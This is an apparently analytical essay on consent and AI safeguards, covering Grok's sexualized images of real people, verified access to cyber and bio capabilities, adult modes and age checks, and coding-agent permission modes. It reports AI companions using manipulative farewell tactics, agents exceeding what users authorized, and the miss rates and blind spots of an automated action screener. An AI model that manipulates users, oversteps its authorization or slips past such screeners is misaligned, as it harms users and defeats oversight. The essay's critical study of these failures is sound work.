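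| Fontana and colleagues | Feb. 19 – Mar. 27; 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | An AI model flagged cases, and one person checked each | 1,526 conversations with a sexualized image of a real person on request (3.05 percent) |

For the January peak, 1.8 million is the safest minimum. The nonprofit's higher estimate includes anyone in underwear or swimwear, and its researchers did not look at the prompts or original photos or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The nonprofit's estimate of about 23,000 images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower figure is appalling.

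Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring consent. In 57 of their 1,526 cases, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Leaving those out reduces the rate to 2.94 percent. But wording is weak evidence of consent, since a man might type "put her in a bikini" with his wife's agreement, and a stranger might type "put me in a bikini" under a stolen photo. The rate also isn't directly comparable to January's 41 percent, because it counts conversations instead of images, requires an explicit request, and covers a period after X had tightened its rules. There was probably a real fall, but these figures don't show how large it was.

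The model that Fontana and colleagues used classified about 81 percent of the people depicted as female. It classified nearly a quarter as private individuals, although in a check it assigned such roles correctly only about half the time. In some cases, people can disagree about whether the person depicted has a claim against the depiction. One user wanted Donald Trump shown in a gothic bunny costume. Cartoonists have drawn rulers in humiliating outfits for centuries, and many people would say that a president has no claim against such a picture. Far fewer would say that about a realistic nude of a president, or about a picture of a schoolteacher in the same costume.

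X limited the image tools on its site to paying users on January 8. About a week later it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed sexual content in private. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. Limiting the tools to paying users is odd on any theory of consent, because a user's subscription doesn't show whether the woman in the photo agreed.

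The company blames "bad actors" and says that they should be prosecuted. The users who requested the pictures certainly wronged the people in them, but a company can also wrong those people when its product makes and publishes the pictures. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the company removed standard safeguards on purpose. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the suit also alleges that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to set Grok apart and make money.

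Dempsey holds that consent doesn't justify an act in the usual way if the person acting would have gone ahead without it. Her theory identifies the flaw in a tool that undresses anyone in any photo, since nothing in the process depends on whether the person depicted has agreed. Taken strictly, it would also mean that the company wronged even a woman who edited her own beach photo, which is hard to believe. A provider could require the person depicted to prove who she is and approve each picture, or it could limit sexual images to invented people. The companion user may have whatever imaginary lover she likes, but if she uploads photos of her ex-husband and asks for a companion based on him, the provider needs his consent.

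Regulators were quick to investigate. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on January 12, as described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and was still gathering evidence. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Union opened its own investigation on January 26 to assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

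In June, Canada's privacy watchdog found that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection statutes. In early December, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

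As reported, none of these proceedings depends on whether the person who typed the request was a willing adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a ban on making cigarettes, which protects smokers who have accepted the danger, with a ban on polluting the air, which protects people who haven't. Rules against sexual pictures of real people are like the pollution ban. They aren't paternalistic toward users, because they protect the people pictured.

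### Verified access to dangerous capabilities

A setting that allows sexual images of real people directly produces the wrong. Cybersecurity and biology are harder cases because the same output can protect people or hurt them. For example, an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can help a defender prove that the flaw is real or an attacker break in.

Anthropic deals with this by releasing one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, people who verify their identity get fewer refusals on security work, and companies can apply for whole teams.

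An applicant to either program is willing, but her willingness doesn't justify giving her access, since the people she could hurt are mostly strangers. The check gives the provider evidence about how likely she is to misuse that access. By verifying a hospital's security engineer, for example, the provider learns that her job calls for exploits, that the police could find her, and that she has a career to lose. These facts make misuse less likely, but they don't mean that another hospital has agreed to anything.

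Passing a check can be strong evidence that an applicant is honest. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is planning an attack, and that the check turns away 95 percent of attackers and 10 percent of honest applicants. About one in 18,000 of those who pass is an attacker. If the provider accepts 50,000 people, it should expect about three attackers among them. Whether three is tolerable depends on what they could do with the model, so a check that is adequate for security work may be far from adequate for biology.

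A job title is also better evidence of skill than of intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, and outside scientists later questioned how much the laboratory evidence could prove. But if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check of his professional role. Thieves can also take over an honest engineer's account, so a provider has to keep monitoring how people use the model after giving them access.

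In security work, the people at risk can sometimes consent. Companies pay *penetration testers* to break into their systems under a contract that names the machines and the dates. A provider could ask the tester for the contract, or have her place a code on the company's website to show that its operators are cooperating. Either would be evidence that the target had consented. That consent would cover only the machines in the contract, not those of a connected supplier. If an exploit works against software that runs on ten million computers, nobody could ask every owner. In biology, this kind of consent is impossible because no one can give it on behalf of everybody who might catch a virus.

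A provider that wants to relax these safeguards therefore has to justify imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it. The usual argument is that these people benefit too, because researchers with access fix flaws and develop vaccines. That is a good argument, but people can benefit without having consented, and those who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. A large bank installs a security fix within hours, but a rural clinic with one part-time technician may take months, and until then it is exposed to anyone who has the exploit.

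Verification also burdens honest people who can't pass. A teenager who wants to test her own router, or a researcher between jobs, gets the weaker model despite having done nothing wrong. On Shiffrin's account, the refusal isn't paternalistic, since the provider isn't telling the teenager what is good for her. It may still be unfair if the provider accepts a company's letterhead as proof but offers people without an employer no way to qualify. A provider could reduce the unfairness by letting them use the stronger model only on systems they can show are theirs.

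### Measuring harm to others

Many relaxed safeguards fall between a private fantasy about invented people and a tool that wrongs someone whenever it works. They include blunt answers about drug chemistry, help with exploits, and political messages written without the usual caution. People argue about them largely by trading anecdotes. The number they need is how much *extra* harm each setting causes to people who didn't choose it:

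extra harm = users × (misuse rate with the setting − misuse rate without it) × average damage per misuse

The rate of abuse without the setting matters because a determined attacker may turn to another tool. If he would have succeeded anyway, relaxing the safeguard added no harm. A provider could estimate the difference by giving access to a random half of the qualified people on a waiting list and comparing confirmed abuse in the two halves after six months. If the setting might do grave harm, the provider would have to start with a small group and a cautious version.

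Fontana and colleagues show that outsiders can do part of this work. But they could see only public posts, so they couldn't compare Spicy Mode with ordinary use or study what people made in private. Providers hold the records needed for both, and regulators such as Ofcom can demand some of them.

Measured rates would also help a provider choose a remedy. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 Grok cases to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for about a fifth of the cases. If misuse of some other setting were that concentrated, suspending a few accounts would help a lot without taking the setting away from everyone. It wouldn't be enough for Grok, because about 44 percent of the cases came from people who appeared only once.

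Counting incidents is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If none of 10,000 verified biologists misuses a model in a year, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. That would be reassuring for a setting that allows crude jokes. But a single misuse involving a pathogen could do more harm than the program ever does good, and no one can wait for enough incidents to measure the rate. Providers can instead run supervised trials, using harmless stand-ins, to measure how much further a novice gets with the model than without it. These trials measure what a person could do with the model, but the number of people who would want to do it remains a guess.

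## Whether an age check is enough for adult modes

All four views agree that a nine-year-old who switches on explicit role-play hasn't consented to it. They disagree about users the provider knows are adults. An age check shows that a user is old enough to choose, but not that she knows what she is choosing or that the product hasn't manipulated her into choosing it. Whether the check is enough for an *adult mode*, a setting that allows sexual or other mature content to users judged to be adults, therefore depends partly on how such a mode affects adults who want it. OpenAI promised an adult mode, worked on it for five months and then stopped, partly because it didn't know what those effects would be.

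### OpenAI's adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had heavily restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for everyone else. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reports that he planned to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." Verified adults would get erotica in December, under the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults." The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the post surprised his staff. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing experts only hours earlier.

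In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In January, the company briefed the council, and all eight members opposed the plan. They expected AI erotica to make some users emotionally dependent and thought minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned against building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway.

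OpenAI then delayed the launch again in early March. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month, OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no release date and that ChatGPT's usual restrictions still applied to requests for erotica.

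OpenAI publicly cited its other priorities and the missing research. The rest comes from unnamed people who gave the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* many reasons. Imagining that the company had a perfect age check helps show which reasons would remain.

A working age check would mostly remove the worry about minors, but employees also feared that willing adults would use the mode compulsively, ask for more and more extreme material, and let it crowd out their friends and partners. The check wouldn't address the business objections either. Some investors saw "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), and some employees couldn't see how erotica served the company's mission. Nor would checking users' ages solve a problem engineers had in training.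 Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

So a perfect age check would have removed only one of several objections. Nobody outside the company can say how much each one mattered. If the investors decided the matter, we can infer very little from the hold about whether the mode would have wronged anyone.

### How the age checks work

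OpenAI uses one age check on nearly everyone and a more intrusive one on some people. The first is *age prediction*, which it began rolling out in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day the user is active and how they use the product over time. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the more restricted version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The estimate can change, so an adult who had full access may later be treated as under 18.

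He can get out by proving his age to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running predictions on that account.

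A selfie alone doesn't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, because software that estimates age from a face is often off by a couple of years. Some bars deal with the same problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Requiring an ID that matches the user's face is much harder to get around, though a teenager may be able to use the ID of an older brother who looks like him.

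Stricter checks put adults' privacy at risk. In 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside contractor. Many of those users had submitted their IDs to prove their age. A leaked list of people who had verified their age to access erotica would be worse. The US Supreme Court nonetheless upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The Court accepted that the law burdens adults' speech but held that the state's interest in shielding children justified the burden.

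### What the 12 percent figure means

The Decoder, citing the *Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million minors a week would have an adult's account.

That number depends on several assumptions. The 12 percent may be a share of individual checks rather than of people, and the rate might have changed before launch. The rate also shouldn't be applied to all 100 million, because teenagers who give their real age go straight to the restricted version without any guessing. If half of them did, the number would fall to 6 million. Not all of those 6 million would use the adult mode, but if one in ten went looking for it and nothing else stood in the way, 600,000 minors would still get explicit chats.

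The Next Web gives the error rate as about 10 percent and explains it as one in ten *users* put in the wrong group, which would be a different statistic. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so misclassifying one in ten would mean 80 million mistakes a week, and most of them could be adults treated as teenagers.

The rate at which a system admits minors is a poor measure on its own, because a provider can lower it as far as it likes by blocking more adults. Suppose 700 million of the weekly users are adults. The error rates below are invented, except for the 12 percent.

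| How sure the system must be that a user is an adult | Minors admitted | Adults blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not very | 20% (20 million) | 1% (7 million) |
| Fairly | 12% (12 million) | 5% (35 million) |
| Very | 3% (3 million) | 20% (140 million) |

An adult who is wrongly blocked will notice and can send a selfie, while a minor who gets in by mistake has no reason to complain. This is a good reason to use age prediction to set everyone's default and to ask for ID only from those who want the explicit setting. If 600,000 misclassified minors tried to switch it on and 5 percent got past the ID check, 30,000 would succeed. Adults who only want help with a spreadsheet would never have to show ID. OpenAI may have had something like this in mind, since The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says the app's code contained a planned age verification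 step for the mode.

OpenAI acknowledges on its current help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate for minors or adults. Without both error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the system has improved since the *Journal*'s report or has just become stricter.

### What OpenAI switched off for teenagers

The teen version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 blocks sexual role-play. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot also may not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers more often to take a break and tells them they don't have to reply right away.

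Putting a teenager in the right version doesn't guarantee that its protections work. Geoffrey Fowler of Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, describes a test in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). A tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself, but the parent got no alert. Other testers continued for up to an hour, also without triggering an alert.

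Elgan argues that the teen version shows OpenAI can switch harmful features off and chooses to leave them on for adults. His conclusion is too quick, because some of these features harm only some people. Many adults like a chatbot with a warm manner and come to no harm from it. He is right, though, that the teen rules don't all have the same rationale. Teenagers are worse than adults at resisting impulses, which is a reason to protect them in particular. But a chatbot that tries to make its user dependent is a problem for adults too, and turning 18 doesn't mean consenting to it. Ortutay (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that adults also form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

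### What chatbots do to willing adults

The best-known experiment is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning use that is compulsive or interferes with daily life.

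The assigned conditions made only modest differences. Voice seemed slightly better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their topics. Daily time with the chatbot predicted outcomes much more clearly. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and they socialized less.

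But the participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't rule out that a bad month made someone both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The researchers had suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the idea made no progress for months. The employees had a point about size, because with about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of text with one of the voices would reliably detect a difference of around 0.22 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. However, a trial too weak to prove harm is also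 too weak to rule it out, and a break reminder has almost no downside.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a week-long version of the experiment, people felt better after each day's session. Anyone who wants to restrict companions has to count that relief as a benefit. But a week is far too short to tell whether people who use companions lose touch with family and friends.

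Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran longer trials with 3,532 people and posted the results in December 2025. They altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, while keeping the rest of the model the same. A month of regular conversations brought no clear benefit to people's emotional or social health. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. This pattern of wanting something more while liking it less is familiar from addiction research, but it doesn't prove that anyone was addicted. Most participants had also signed up for a study rather than sought out a companion.

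People who do seek one out are harder to study, because nobody assigned them to it. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 244 of them donated their chats. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, confided in it a lot and had little support from other people. Lonely people look for company, so we'd expect this pattern even if the app helped them somewhat.

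The closest thing to evidence on *explicit* role-play is what happened when the companion app Replika abruptly removed it in February 2023. Users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. The company soon restored the old behavior for existing customers. De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that users mourned companions that seemed to have become someone else. Some adults had clearly become deeply attached, but we can't tell from the episode whether the explicit scenes caused the attachment, or whether these people were better or worse off before the change.

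Serious attachment seems to be rare among ChatGPT's users in general. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people. The rate could be far higher among people who choose an explicit companion, and none of these trials randomly assigned anyone to use one.

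### How the four views read this evidence

Mill and Feinberg would want the user to be told about these findings. The risk of growing lonelier falls on her, she has weeks or months to notice it happening, and she may think an hour of pleasure each night is worth it. They would consider the age check nearly enough, provided she also gets the facts and nobody pressures her.

People who hold that consent cannot excuse some serious harms have little objection to the explicit scenes themselves, since increased loneliness is not as serious as maiming and words about invented characters injure nobody. They would focus on the adviser's phrase about a suicide coach. If a character who plays the user's lover tells her that they could be together in death, neither her age nor her opt-in makes this permissible, because the rule against encouraging suicide has to apply within the story too.

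Kirk and colleagues' results are most useful to soft paternalists. If attachment grows while enjoyment fades, a choice that was voluntary in January can be much less voluntary by October, even though the setting never changed. An age check happens once, so it can't detect this. Soft paternalists would have the company ask the user again after some months, in its own voice. But they shouldn't assume that every lonely adult is incapable of choosing, since the evidence doesn't support that and loneliness is a very good reason to want company.

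Those who stress that consent covers only the person who gives it would argue that an adult who opts in can't accept, on a 14-year-old boy's behalf, the risk that the same product reaches him, so the provider has to justify the age check's error rate to him and his parents. They would say the same about anyone whose photos a user uploads. A neglected husband is a harder case. He may be badly hurt, but he probably has no more right to stop his wife from reading or writing erotica than to forbid her novels.

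### Laws for everyone and laws for minors

Legislators disagree about this too. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours in a long session, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives operators some duties toward all users and others only toward users they know are minors. Australia's industry codes, which began to cover companion chatbots in March 2026, are meant to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

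| Rule | Protection for adults | Extra protection for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Regular notices that it's an AI; procedure for suicidal users | None |
| California | Notice if a reasonable person might be misled; procedure for suicidal users | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexually explicit images |
| Australia | Little in these codes | Age checks before sexual or self-harm content |
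| GUARD Act (bill) | Notices that it's an AI | No companions at all |

Under the Australian approach, passing the age check is enough for nearly everything. It makes no difference in New York, where the statute has no exception for adults who would rather not see the notices. An anti-paternalist can object to that, but the notice takes two seconds to read, and Mill, who opposed paternalism himself, approved of warning labels on poison.

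A better complaint is that the notice will do little for the woman with the companion, who already knows that it's software, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests. In another study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues found a more promising target, which is how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of farewells, the companion used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making her feel guilty or hinting at something she'd miss. In experiments, such tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

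A ban on these tactics would protect adults without overruling them, since the woman has just said that she wants to leave. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 go further and would require providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence in users of any age and intervene. That might help people whom a notice can't. But companies would also have to read intimate conversations for symptoms, and a user who enjoys those conversations would have to accept a company's judgment of them.

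### The explicit role-play example

The woman from the opening section is a verified adult who switches on explicit role-play with her AI companion. Her verified age and her opt-in make it permissible for the provider to write the scenes, if it also takes a few other steps.

The company has to tell the user, in a short paragraph next to the adult-mode switch, what she is accepting. Some people grow attached to companions and find it hard to cut down. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, though nobody knows how much of that the chatbot causes. The company stores the conversations and earns more if she stays longer. If she reads this and turns the setting on, she has waived any complaint about explicit content and about ordinary attachment, since she knew it might happen. The waiver holds even if she is lonely or the staff would prefer her to spend time with other people.

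An adult who opts in to a romantic companion hasn't waived her claim against manipulation. If the companion sulks when she says goodnight, the provider wrongs her, because she agreed to a fictional lover, not to a sales technique. She could ask for a jealous character, but even then the jealousy shouldn't keep her from closing the app or canceling her subscription. The characters must be fictional adults. If she says she wants to die, the chatbot must stop the role-play and talk to her plainly, whatever her settings.

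Suppose that eight months later she spends four hours a night with the companion and has stopped seeing her friends. The provider should step outside the character, show her the hours and ask whether this is what she wants. If she says she has never been happier, it should believe her and leave the setting on. She may be wrong, but adults are also free to marry badly or move to the wrong city. If she says she has tried to cut down three times and can't, the provider should offer her a nightly limit that takes a few days to undo, and it should stop the companion from messaging her first. Both steps help her do what she has said she wants. The provider shouldn't delete the companion overnight, as Replika more or less did.

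An adult mode therefore needs an age check, but an age check alone doesn't make it permissible. A provider that carefully verifies a user's passport must also keep the AI companion from begging her to stay.

The research that OpenAI says it wants could change this verdict, and a waiting-list trial would be a good way to do it. The company could give the mode to a random half of verified adult volunteers now and to the rest a year later, and regularly ask both groups about loneliness, relationships and failed attempts to cut down. To detect a rise from 2 to 3 percent in the share of users who try and fail to cut down, it would need about 3,800 people in each group. Each group would be larger than any entire trial described above, but still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

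If the mode made people somewhat lonelier on average but they could stop when they wanted to, the provider should say so next to the opt-in switch and could still offer the mode. If a large share of users wanted to stop and couldn't, their opt-in on the first day would be poor evidence of consent by the end of the year, and the provider should build in limits from the start or not offer the mode. Evidence that the mode led to suicides would be a reason to withdraw it, but a trial of this size couldn't reliably detect such an effect, so the provider would also have to investigate individual cases.

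The trial could give a third group an equally warm companion without the sexual content. If that group became just as dependent, the explicit scenes would not be causing the harm, and providers would be checking age for the wrong feature. Warm companions are already available to any adult, usually without opting in.

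## Whether broad agent permissions cover what the agent then does

The developer who turns off an agent's approvals doesn't know which commands she is allowing, because the agent will choose them only as it works, whereas the woman who switches on explicit role-play knows roughly what she will get. This difference leads to the second disagreement among the four views, which is whether a person can consent in advance to acts that nobody has yet specified.

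People often give others permission to act without approving each act in advance. A house-sitter may throw out the milk or call a plumber without phoning the owners, and a power of attorney can let a daughter pay bills that haven't arrived yet. But such permissions have limits even when nobody wrote them down. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient in Minnesota agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse shape and operated on that one. The state's supreme court held that operating on an ear she hadn't agreed to was battery, even if he did it well.

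Mill and Feinberg would let the developer give as broad a permission as she likes over her own affairs, provided she can take it back. Soft paternalists would first ask what she knew when she gave it. With a coding agent, what she knew depends on which arrangement she picked.

### What a coding agent lets its user choose

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has four main arrangements, and other coding agents have close equivalents.

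| Arrangement | What runs without asking | What the user knows when she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Little beyond reading files | The exact command, though often not its effects |
| Standing rules | Any command that fits a rule she wrote | The type of command, but not the later occasions |
| Screening by a second model | Whatever the second model doesn't block | The task, and roughly what the screener should stop |
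| No checks | Everything | The task, and perhaps how the agent has behaved so far |

Even a user who approves each action individually may not know what they are allowing. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A single action may also not contain the information the user needs, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose the agent asks to save the results of a database query to a file, and twenty minutes later asks to copy the project folder to a shared drive. Each request looks harmless, but together they put the customer table where the whole company can read it.

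A user who writes a standing rule approves a category of commands instead of a single command. Allowing the code formatter has predictable results, but allowing every command that starts with `python` permits nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files, send email or install other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were about as broad as the `python` rule. Rules also stay in force after the situation that prompted them has passed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

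Claude Code's version of screening is called *auto mode*. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, reading files and editing the project's own files need no review, but a second model judges most other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It must determine whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action would help with her goal. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask her.

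*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that such a reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. Anthropic lets users add to the list of things its screener blocks, though few are likely to do so.

The last arrangement, turned on with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes the checks altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against using it outside isolated environments.

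These choices are spreading beyond programming. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a user's apps under rules the user writes, with a separate check before the agent acts.

Auto mode began as an opt-in, but for many people it is now the default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A user who has never opened the settings hasn't waived anything, so if the screener lets a bad command through, Anthropic can't reply that she chose auto mode. The company has to defend the default on its merits, and its main defense is that people were barely checking anyway.

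### How closely people look

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count in August 2026; Anthropic gave a figure of 93 percent in an earlier post. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97 percent of them. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the *plans* the agent proposes. Some of the gap exists because a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, but users evidently do read plans.

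Many users stop approving actions one at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in early 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they switched from checking each step to watching the agent and intervening. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike automatic approval quit before reaching 750 sessions. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks.

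The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This is *approval fatigue*, the tendency of people who face many permission requests to approve them without paying attention. It also leads people to turn off the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent run everything without asking. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

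Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode's screener then judged the same commands.

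The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and the screener stopped 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the screener missed. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the screener's rate stayed flat. Part of that decline may reflect a change in who was still clicking rather than fatigue, because fast clickers may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful readers.

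Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It makes both the agent and the screener, and it advertises that teams using auto mode finish about 25 percent more code changes, so it stood to benefit if manual approval did worse than the screener. The testers also had less at stake than a developer whose own shop could go down. Someone who reads every command carefully would presumably do much better than 13.6 percent.

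The screener did worse in an earlier test, where Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. It let 17 percent of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic calls the 17 percent figure "the honest number" and says auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Vague instructions seem to make overreach hardest to catch. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a separate benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some oversteps when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

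Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and tasks, a model graded the sessions, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

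Despite these doubts, clicking to approve commands is still a poor safeguard. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands twice as often as the testers did, they would miss more than 70% of them.

Asking for approval more often can even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who gets tired, and finds that the safest policy is to ask about fewer than all of the agent's actions. For a rough calculation with the testers' figures, suppose one agent asks about all 500 of its actions in a day. If the reviewer stops 17 percent of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that, he stops about 6 percent overall. A second agent asks about only five actions, which include just half of the dangerous ones. Reviewing them takes him a minute and he is still fresh, so he stops 17 percent of that half. That is 8.5 percent overall, which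 is still terrible but better than the first agent's result.

So a provider that says "you approved that command" relies on weak evidence of consent. The testers were adults, nobody threatened them, and the command was on the screen, but most of them had apparently stopped taking it in. A user may be partly to blame for that, but a provider that has measured the decline in attention knows that the eightieth approval is weaker evidence of consent than the third, and it can't honestly treat them alike.

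By contrast, a developer who reads these figures and then picks auto mode has made one considered decision to accept a risk, which may well be better consent than clicking to approve 500 times. But she hasn't authorized every command that gets past the screener, just as parents who hire a babysitter after checking references haven't agreed to everything the babysitter might do.

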